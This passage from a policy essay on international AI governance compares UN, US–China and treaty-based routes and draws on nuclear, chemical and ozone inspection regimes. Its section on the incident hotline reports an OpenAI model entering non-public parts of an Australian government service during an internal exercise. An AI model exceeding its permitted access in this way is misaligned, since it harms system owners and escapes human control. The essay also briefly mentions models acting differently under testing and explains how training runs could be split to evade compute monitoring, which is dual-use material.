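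The Millennium Project's route has more steps. In 2025 its head, Jerome Glenn, chaired an expert panel that advised a council of former General Assembly presidents. The experts recommended a special session of the General Assembly on AGI, followed by work on an observatory to track progress and give early warnings, an international system of best practices and certification, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency.

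The special session is the easiest of these to obtain, because a majority of UN members can request one and no country has a veto. The observatory could also start without a treaty, though like the scientific panel it would have only the information that companies and governments chose to share. Certification is harder, because a certificate means little until evaluators agree on what counts as a safe result, and the institutes' guidance does not settle that. The feasibility study could begin at once, since it costs little and would give negotiators a design to debate.

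*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes binding powers much sooner. The IAIGO would be a treaty body under UN auspices with a general assembly, an executive council, a scientific board and a commission on ethics and equity. It would enforce a worldwide moratorium on unauthorized AGI development, coordinate an international research program, and supervise how AGI is released and how its benefits are shared.

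Christoph divides the work into three overlapping phases. Governments would write the legal framework in the first two years, build capacity and run pilot programs in years two to four, and reach full operation in years four to seven. If they started in January 2027, the organization would be fully operational between 2032 and 2034. This schedule suits an ordinary international agency but fits badly with a moratorium, because developers could keep building for several years before anyone enforced it. The MIRI plan has a similar delay before enforcement, though it begins with two governments and so needs fewer signatures.

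His technical definition also needs revision, because an organization using it would spend its first years licensing models that nobody considers AGI. One of his thresholds for AGI development is a training run above 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² operations. That is less than a thousandth of California's threshold for a frontier model and less than a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. His other threshold is a computer capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second. About 1,000 H100 chips have that capacity, and at full speed they could reach the training threshold in a day.

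### Washington and Beijing start talking

US and Chinese officials opened talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but failed to hold a second session. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risk. China seemed to see them more as one pillar of a stable relationship, similar to earlier talks on climate.

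Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again at an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This time AI became part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides held their first dialogue during a round of economic consultations in the United States in September, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been the main American spokesman. The link to trade gives the AI dialogue regular meetings and attention from senior officials. It also exposes the dialogue to tariff disputes, and finance and trade officials are not the people who test models.

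At their Washington summit later that month, the leaders agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ in only two details. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

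Although harmless in a press release, the difference in names would matter in a treaty, because a country could argue that a duty covering "super intelligence" did not apply to its current models.

### What happened in November

Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge. He described the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as a chance to advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange.

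Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Published accounts of the meeting mention AI but not a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and also had trade and Iran to discuss. If this was the promised November exchange, it left little time to compare testing methods.

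Its one claimed result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This appears to go further than a November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". An automated air-defense system might violate the broader version but comply with the narrower one.

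The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. The two governments did agree to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. One way to test Bessent's claim is to check whether that plan includes the military commitment in writing.

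### An alarm without a list of emergencies

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the US–China route, but much of how it would work is unspecified. After the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it or what should follow an alert.

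Press reports compare the US–China AI channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 those two governments also agreed to report particular events, such as an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centers for exchanging notifications. The AI channel is at the same early stage as the 1963 hotline, and Washington and Beijing could add a list of events to report and a duty officer within months if they wanted to.

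A recent incident suggests what the list should cover. OpenAI said that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company's servers and might have taken it for espionage. A prompt call could have made clear that no government had ordered it. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as quoted by EconoTimes.

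The call can happen only if the American government knows about the incident. California's 15-day reports go to a state office, and the Super Intelligence Force's demand for incident reports is not binding. The speed of a hotline between governments therefore depends on how quickly companies report incidents. Both countries should legally require companies to report cross-border incidents within hours. The hotline depends on this small piece of national regulation.

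The Chinese side may also not answer. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US secretary of defense. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues in its title that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". Regular drills would help build that habit, and a missed drill would be an early sign that the channel does not work. At the September summit, the two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two lines should probably connect, since an AI incident could look like a military one.

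Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say the talks offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. This self-interested argument may help win support for the dialogue in Washington, but it also gives Chinese delegates a reason to say as little as possible. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Methods for checking whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested would be a good candidate, because each side benefits if the other's tests work.

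### Summits, institutes and a Chinese organization

Several other forums already exist, including the AI summits, which began at Bletchley and moved to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027. The guest list has grown, and the official theme has changed from "safety" to "action" and then "impact". The summit declarations have also attracted more support as their commitments have weakened. China signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, both Washington and Beijing endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits and contained no enforceable commitments.

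The network of safety institutes, by contrast, has moved toward narrow technical questions. But China is not a member, and CAISI relied on published weights to test China's GLM-5.2. A technical working group under the US–China dialogue could fill that gap without requiring either country to join the other's institutions.

China has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025 and offered the city as the headquarters. The proposal emphasizes cooperation on development and help for poorer countries, which many governments find more attractive than discussing catastrophic risk. American membership was never likely, because three days before Li's announcement the White House had published an AI Action Plan that promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Xi spoke again about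 shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai in July 2026.

The proposal fits awkwardly with China's position on the UN. When asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A separate organization in Shanghai could support the UN's work on access to AI, but it could also draw members, money and staff away from the UN.

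| Forum | Participants | What it can produce | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | A yearly report on the evidence | A right to companies' data |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN members, companies, scientists, civil society | A summary by the co-chairs | Power to negotiate, and its own budget |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Incident alerts, exchanges on testing | An agreed list of incidents |
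| AI summits | Invited governments and companies | Political declarations | A permanent secretariat |
| Network of institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Joint tests, technical guidance | China, and authority over developers |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (Chinese proposal) | States that choose to join | Help with access, common standards | American support |

### The deadline for red lines

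In September 2025, as world leaders gathered at the UN, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach an international political agreement by the end of 2026 banning certain AI behaviors and uses, with strong means of enforcement. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

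With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement. The closest they have come is the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen. It concerns one of the listed dangers and involves the two most important countries, but it has no published text or means of enforcement, and the other 191 UN members had no part in it. The tests and thresholds in the September 2026 statement would help enforce red lines, but neither Washington nor Beijing signed it.

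The last opportunity is in mid-December, when Trump hosts the G20 summit in Miami and is due to meet Xi for the fourth time this year. A broad agreement there is unlikely. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The campaign may have asked for too much at once. A government can promise not to give a machine control of nuclear weapons without any inspection system, and two governments have more or less done so. A ban on self-copying systems needs a definition, a test and someone to run the test. Negotiators could sign the simple prohibitions first and refer the technical ones to the institutes, with a deadline for reporting back. Critics would object that a short list of easy promises lets governments announce success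 and stop, and the summits lend that objection some support.

### Why the talks might go no further

American distrust of the UN is the largest obstacle to the UN route. At a Security Council debate in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. The United States has more to lose than most countries from majority voting, because it is home to several of the leading AI companies but has only one of 193 votes. Officials also fear that authoritarian governments would use a UN body to legitimize censorship. These are reasonable objections to a regulator, but they are much weaker against a panel that only summarizes research.

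Rivalry threatens the bilateral route more. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and changes in Washington as tests of the whole relationship. An incident line needs to survive such quarrels because it is most useful when relations are bad. The simplest way to protect it would be to give it a separate written agreement and its own staff, outside the trade talks.

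Smaller states have a different complaint, which is that two powers settling the rules between themselves could favor their own interests. Camelli and de Mooij cite figures showing that 118 countries take no part in existing international AI governance initiatives and that more than 150 have no data center for AI work. There is also a practical reason to include other countries. The new American chip rules reach into third countries because companies can rent computing power there, and any later monitoring system would need those host governments to cooperate.

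Talks can also take the place of action. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government in that position can point to a dialogue whenever someone asks for a law, which is easy to do when the forum has no deadline and publishes no results. It is hard to prove that talks have replaced action, because nobody knows what the government would have done without them.

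### Which forum should come first

Supporters of the UN argue that only a universal body can produce rules that most countries regard as fair, and that rules made by a small group of countries are hard to open to others later. Camelli and de Mooij concede that smaller groups can move faster on technical standards, but argue that only the UN can bring together governments, companies and the people AI affects.

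The case for starting with Washington and Beijing is that American and Chinese companies build most frontier models. An agreement without those two governments would mostly bind countries that have no frontier developers. Two arms control precedents partly support this approach. The 1990 chemical weapons accord between the United States and the Soviet Union led to a global ban. The same two countries presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and other countries then won a promise of disarmament talks and stronger wording on peaceful nuclear technology before the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. Starting bilaterally did not stop smaller states from improving the text, although many of them complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise on disarmament.

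The choice between the UN and a US–China channel matters less now than it will once governments have to vote on binding rules. Neither depends on the other, since the UN panel can publish a report without American approval and the two governments can talk without the UN's. It makes sense to run both, using the bilateral channel for incidents and exchanges between testers, and the UN for public evidence and access for poorer countries. The two are not yet linked, but the United States and China could agree to send the scientific panel a yearly summary of the incidents they have reported to each other, with sensitive details removed. Other governments would then know whether the channel is in use, and the panel would have some evidence that companies had not chosen to publish.

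If the bilateral talks stall, the countries that signed the September 2026 statement could agree on common tests and a shared list of reportable incidents. They would have no authority over American or Chinese laboratories, but they could make the tests a condition of selling models in their markets, as the EU already does with its own rules. This would influence frontier development more slowly, but the countries would not have to wait for the United States or China to include them.

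## Founding an international agency with the right to inspect

A government decides what to report over a hotline. To check the report, inspectors have to visit the site, which requires a treaty obliging the host country to admit them. Governments built inspection systems for nuclear material and chemical weapons, but phased out ozone-depleting gases without one. Each of the three regimes gained its powers in a different order.

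### Nuclear energy: the agency before the duties

In March 1946 a report by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not safely oversee nuclear plants under national control. It proposed an international authority to run the dangerous plants itself. The report left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added "immediate and certain" punishment that Security Council members could not veto.

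Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, describes the talks in *A forerunner of the NPT?*. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed mainly about the order of events. Under the American plan, foreign staff would first enter the Soviet Union to survey its uranium, and the United States would surrender its weapons last. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted all atomic weapons destroyed within three months of ratification, with each state policing itself. Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first, which was the bomb for Washington and secrecy for Moscow.

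In June 1947 Gromyko moved closer to the American position by proposing a control commission that would inspect national plants regularly, investigate suspected violations, and leave punishment to the Security Council. The Western majority rejected the idea. Goldschmidt believes that a treaty along these lines could have slowed or even prevented the arms race. Soviet archives make this doubtful. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had launched a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and that Gromyko later felt certain Stalin would never have given it up. Neither government trusted the plan, so a better sequence would probably not have saved it.

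President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller bargain in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but it could inspect only what it had helped to supply or what states asked it to inspect. Fischer (2007), who helped draft the agency's statute, recalls that India and its supporters accepted inspections only to get American technology, and that the Soviet Union called the inspections a "spider's web" meant to trap developing countries.

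The first rules, in 1961, reflected this resistance and covered only reactors with a heat output below 100 megawatts. Inspectors had to give a week's notice of a routine visit, and the host government chose their airport and route. In 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly dropped its opposition, largely because it was worried about West Germany's nuclear program. The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* records the extension of the rules to large reactors in 1964. In 1966 the rules expanded to plants that reprocess spent fuel, and in 1968 to plants that make new fuel.

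The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force from 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, including inspections, on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. A committee of nearly 50 states then needed 82 meetings to write the model agreement for these full-scope safeguards, according to *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020).

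That agreement limited inspections as a compromise with West Germany and Japan, which feared industrial espionage and without which the treaty would have achieved little. Inspectors normally visited only agreed points inside plants that a government had declared. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member, had built a secret weapons program out of their sight. IAEA officials could make some improvements under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which requires much fuller declarations and gives inspectors wider access, but only in states that accept it.

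Mayhew (2023) finds that much of this development was a reaction to events. Starting with weak powers won members and gave the agency time to learn, but the early concessions were hard to undo. For example, from 1971, states with very little nuclear material could suspend most of their inspection duties. The board called the original exemption a weakness in 2005, yet 15 states still had it in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

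### Chemical weapons: inspectors from the first day

By contrast, diplomats in Geneva worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992 and produced a complete treaty, with a long annex on inspections. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. In between, a preparatory commission in The Hague hired and trained inspectors, bought equipment and wrote procedures, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could begin inspecting within weeks of the treaty taking effect.

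This order was possible because the Cold War had ended and Washington and Moscow wanted to destroy their aging stocks. Chemical companies had also taken part in trial inspections and supported the convention. Unlike the NPT, the convention gives every member the same basic duties, so international inspectors went to American and Russian military sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, with stricter controls on those that have few peaceful uses. It also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No government has used this right, partly because an accusation can damage diplomatic relations and finding nothing would embarrass the accuser.

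Negotiating a treaty as complete as the Chemical Weapons Convention took twelve years. The strong inspection rights in its text did not ensure honest declarations. Syria joined in 2013, but inspectors kept finding gaps in what it had declared, and chemical attacks continued during its civil war.

### Ozone: a framework and a fast protocol

The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most aerosol uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), while the European Community preferred to cap production. In March 1985 they settled for the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement on research and cooperation that set no limit on any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

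The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in January 1989. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In London in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000 and created a fund for developing countries. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996, and in Kigali in 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate.

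Governments could tighten the protocol's limits quickly because a two-thirds vote can lower the limit on a chemical already listed. The decision binds every member without new ratifications. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The Montreal Protocol has no international inspectors. Governments report their own figures, and scientists can compare them with measurements of the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air sampling can't detect an undeclared AI training run, so relying on self-reporting would be much riskier for AI than for ozone.

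| | Nuclear | Chemical | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Agency, 1957 | Complete treaty, 1993 | Framework convention, 1985 |
| Binding limits | 1970 | 1997 | 1989 |
| Inspection | Limited from 1961, all declared material from the early 1970s, wider from 1997 | Military and industrial sites from 1997 | None |
| Ratifications needed | 43, including the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | Any 65 | 11, covering two-thirds of world consumption |
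| Main cost | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret program | Twelve years of talks | Dependence on governments' own figures |

### Should the agency or the duties come first?

An agency founded early gains experience that later treaties can draw on. When diplomats wrote the NPT, they could refer to methods that inspectors had already tried in real reactors. But the IAEA attracted members because it had something to offer, and an AI agency would have less, since most countries can already buy access to good models. Advanced chips are the scarcest thing it could offer, but the United States would have to grant export licenses in exchange for inspections.

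The NPT also does not require the nuclear powers to accept inspections, whereas an AI agency would be of little use unless it inspected the leaders, the United States and China. The chemical treaty is a better model on this point, and its preparatory commission offers a way to combine the two orders. Governments could agree on binding duties and have a trained inspectorate ready on the day they take effect.

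Some of that training can begin before an agreement is signed. In 1962 the United States voluntarily placed four of its reactors under IAEA inspection. The United States or Britain could similarly open a data center for AI inspectors to practice in, which would make it harder for other governments to dismiss inspections as something the leading powers impose only on others.

### Few members or many?

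In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that an agreement is usually stronger if a few committed states start it and admit others over time. Suppose three governments want inspectors in every large data center and seven want only voluntary reports. If all ten write the treaty by majority vote, it will provide only for voluntary reports. If the three go first, each newcomer must accept inspections to join, and by the time the reluctant states arrive, they are too few to weaken the rules.

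The argument is hard to apply to AI because the most willing states are not the most important ones. Neither the United States nor China signed the September 2026 call for mandatory testing. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) sees a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. A strict treaty among the signatories would give inspectors access to very few frontier developers. MIRI's plan to begin with the United States and China would solve that problem, but it requires deep commitments from two governments that have shown little willingness to make them.

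Michael Gilligan, another political scientist, pointed out in 2004 that broad membership weakens an agreement mainly when every member must adopt the same policy. An AI treaty could avoid this by tying duties to the amount of hardware a country hosts. Every member would report its large data centers and track imported chips, but only those with very large clusters would receive regular inspections. Kenya could then join with few duties without weakening the rules for the United States. The NPT also has unequal duties, but it assigns them according to who had tested a bomb before 1967, which many members resent. With a hardware threshold, the same rules would apply to any country that crossed it.

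### Framework convention or complete treaty?

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, contains the fullest design for the framework route. The convention would set out three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about its future. It would create little more than a conference of the member states, so that states could agree to it quickly. Protocols would supply the detail, starting with one on AI safety, which a core group could adopt before it became universal.

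The safety protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- Negligible risk: no common rules.
- Manageable risk: developers and users need a license, which national regulators issue under international standards.
- Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- Unacceptable risk: nobody may build it until better safeguards exist.

Five bodies would support the tiers: a council of governments to make the political decisions, a scientific commission to assess the risks, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, an adjudicator to settle disputes, and the joint laboratory. The agency would mostly accredit national regulators and check their work, and would license developers directly only in countries without a regulator.

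The tiers could adapt to slow or fast progress without a new treaty, but they depend on measurements that nobody can yet make. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite the nuclear industry's usual limit of one severe accident to a reactor core in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by studying its pumps and valves, but no evaluator can say whether a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is above or below such a limit. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious reasonable estimate, which might put many commercial models in the tier reserved for the joint laboratory. The United States would then have to close much of its most valuable industry or move it into an international body. A first protocol would be much easier to sign if it included only the licensing and prohibition tiers.

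Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine whether a framework is the right instrument. Its main advantage is that rival governments can join before they agree on details. The two authors warn that separate treaties might otherwise produce two competing systems, an American-led one on model safety and another, perhaps led by China, on sharing benefits. A detailed treaty written in haste could also lock in bad rules for decades.

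The drawback is that the details may come very late. The Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after the climate convention did, and the Paris Agreement 22 years after. Villalobos and Maas cite an argument by the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück that governments often choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so they face the same disagreement when they start on the protocol. The Montreal Protocol came quickly because a few companies made most CFCs and could develop substitutes, and because the ozone hole gave governments vivid evidence. AI also has few leading producers, but there is no comparable substitute for it.

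Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would set precise duties wherever states already agree, such as a ban on certain systems, and leave the rest for later. It would also list the protocols members must negotiate, perhaps with dates. An existing or new institution would verify compliance immediately.

This is the most convincing of the designs, but the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, a precedent the proposal mentions, shows its weak point. That convention regulated shipments in detail but left liability to a protocol. Governments adopted the protocol in 1999, and 25 years later it still lacked enough ratifications to take effect. A duty to negotiate does not guarantee a result, as the NPT's unfulfilled promise of disarmament also shows. It would be safer to attach a basic inspection annex to the AGI convention from the start and let members replace it when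 they agree on something better.

The Montreal voting rule belongs in the same annex. Members could then lower a compute threshold by a two-thirds vote as algorithms improve, without asking a hundred parliaments to ratify each change. New kinds of duty, such as controls on research, should still need ratification.

### Who must ratify, and who votes?

The chemical treaty could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it, so no single government could hold it up. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, any one of which can block it, and it is still not in force three decades after it opened for signature. Its preparatory commission has built a worldwide network of sensors that has detected North Korea's nuclear tests, but the commission cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

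Montreal's rule, which counted shares of consumption as well as states, looks well suited to AI, but the share required matters a great deal. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 percent. With a two-thirds requirement, the United States and ten small countries could bring a treaty into force without China. With a 90 percent requirement, both countries would have to join, so either could block the treaty.

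Having two start dates would reduce this problem. Reporting duties and a preparatory commission could begin after about 20 ratifications. Limits on training, which neither power would accept alone, could begin once both had ratified. Other countries would then have a working organization even if one of the two delayed for years.

Voting rules matter most when a powerful member is under suspicion. Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment, but the Soviet Union had joined the UN on condition that it had a veto. The IAEA later separated judging violations from punishing them. Its board can find a state in violation by vote and report it, but the Security Council, where the veto still applies, decides on any sanctions. An AI treaty could copy this division and add the chemical treaty's rule that a challenge inspection proceeds unless a large majority objects, a protection that MIRI's unanimity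 rule lacks.

### What inspectors would examine

Inspectors would want to know how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, and what their owners have used them for. The available methods are most reliable for counting chips, less reliable for locating them, and least reliable for determining how they have been used. The ratings below come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

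| Object | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Satellite images, equipment controls, monitoring of new construction | Deployable now | Chips made before the treaty |
| Chips | A registry from factory to destruction | Near-term | Smuggling and false records |
| Data centers | Visits, electricity records | Deployable now | Labor-intensive visits; electricity use does not identify the task |
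| Training records | Saved snapshots of a model that inspectors can check | Needs research | No provably secure version |
| Running computations | Secure areas inside chips that certify the work | Needs research | Designed for small tasks rather than whole clusters |

A chip registry could start at the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made chips at or near the leading edge in 2023. Inspectors could then visit a data center and compare the serial numbers on randomly chosen racks with the registry. They could use infrared images, which show waste heat, to look for undeclared sites.

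Electricity use is a rougher indicator. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 150 kilowatts on average, less than some large supermarkets use. A modern frontier training run needs far more power and would stand out, but so would a climate simulation on a similar machine. No published study measures how often monitoring electricity use would raise false alarms.

Training records would be the best evidence of what the chips did. In one proposal, software on each chip regularly saves the model's weights and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors collect hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer hands over a transcript of the training run. The inspectors then repeat selected parts of the run on a computer both sides trust and check that the results match. This would expose a developer who trained a different model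 from the one it declared. But cheating might still be possible, because researchers have not proved the protocols secure or shown that they work on a frontier run.

AI hardware is arguably easier to count than nuclear material, despite critics' objection that inspectors can count uranium but not AI. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas uranium and plutonium pass through some plants as liquids and powders, and every measurement has an error. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent comes to 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

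The objection is stronger in two other respects. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as it is now. A developer can also divide its work. BLOOM's training took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which an evader could in theory present as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each, spread across several cloud companies. Inspectors would notice only if the companies shared their records. There is also almost no research on how an agency could check how people run a finished model.

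Inspection methods do not have to be impossible to defeat. A government laboratory could open up a few chips and disable their monitoring circuits, but doing this to thousands would be slow and leave traces. The IAEA similarly puts metal seals on nuclear equipment so that tampering leaves evidence. It would be much more dangerous if a government had a factory build a hidden flaw into every chip, so inspectors would need to test chips independently of the countries that make them.

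This suggests that a founding treaty should start modestly, with a chip registry, declarations of data centers, and visits to declared and suspected sites. Drafters could list checks of training records as a future method and let members add it by vote once it works. The treaty should include the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, since inspectors without it missed Iraq's secret nuclear work.

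### Secrets, sovereignty and the Senate

Inspectors would want to examine the same computers that hold a developer's most valuable secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through "managed access", which lets a host cover equipment, put away papers and log off computer systems during a challenge inspection. These measures work when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but at a data center they could hide the whole violation.

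Drafters can still protect developers by limiting what inspectors see and take away. Counting chips does not reveal a model's design, and hashes let inspectors confirm that a record is unchanged without reading it first. Repeating part of a training run is more intrusive, because the model has to be on the trusted computer. The West German and Japanese precedent is a warning against restricting where inspectors may go instead.

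Military sites are harder to bring under inspection. The NPT allows a state to withdraw material from ordinary safeguards for non-explosive military uses, such as submarine reactors. A similar exemption for AI would encourage governments to relabel their largest data centers as military. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exemption, but its members had agreed to give up the weapons entirely, and no major power has offered to give up military AI. A workable compromise would let inspectors count the chips and measure the electricity use at a military site without examining what the chips are used for. Inspectors could then at least tell whether the site was large enough for a forbidden training run.

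Smaller countries will object more to foreign control of their chips than to inspections. Some proposals would let an outside authority disable chips remotely, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that many importing states would find this unacceptable because it gives chip-producing countries, above all the United States, so much leverage. Requiring several governments to consent to a shutdown might help, but nobody has worked out the details. Leaving remote shutdown out of the founding treaty would make it easier for these countries to join, and the agency could still carry out inspections.

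In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0. It rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. That deadline helped supporters, because without ratification the United States would have had no seat on the first Executive Council and Americans could not have served as inspectors.

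But the senators attached 28 conditions. One forbids sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad, and another requires a search warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. A law passed the next year lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds. An AI treaty would probably attract similar conditions, and a presidential right of refusal would damage it far more, because so much of the world's frontier training takes place in the United States.

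A president could avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties by asking both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary legislation, as Richard Nixon did for a 1972 accord limiting Soviet and American missiles. Congress would still need to pass the domestic law that gives inspectors access to private companies. Putting both in one bill would prevent the United States from promising other countries inspections that its own courts would not allow. Neither route is likely to be open while Donald Trump opposes global regulation of AI, but the preparatory work on registries and trial inspections does not depend on either.

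## Making states and companies comply

An inspector's finding matters only if it has consequences. For nuclear and chemical weapons, the most serious penalties depend on the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto them. In February 2017, for example, Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons. Roadmaps for AI therefore propose penalties that governments can impose without the Council. Belfield would withhold advanced chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes restricting trade with countries whose AI rules fall short. MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes sanctions first and force as the last step.

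The plans add these penalties at different times. Belfield would leave the chip cutoff until last, once governments can track chips and an agency can judge national rules. Trager and colleagues would make trade limits part of the standards themselves, perhaps after some lead time. MIRI's penalties start with the treaty. All three plans work mainly through governments, so a company would lose chips or customers because of where it operates. Its own regulator would handle fines and stop orders.

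| | Chip access (Belfield) | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Protective actions (MIRI agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Exporting governments, relying on an international agency | An international body certifies; each government applies its own trade law | The Executive Council; in the last resort, any single member |
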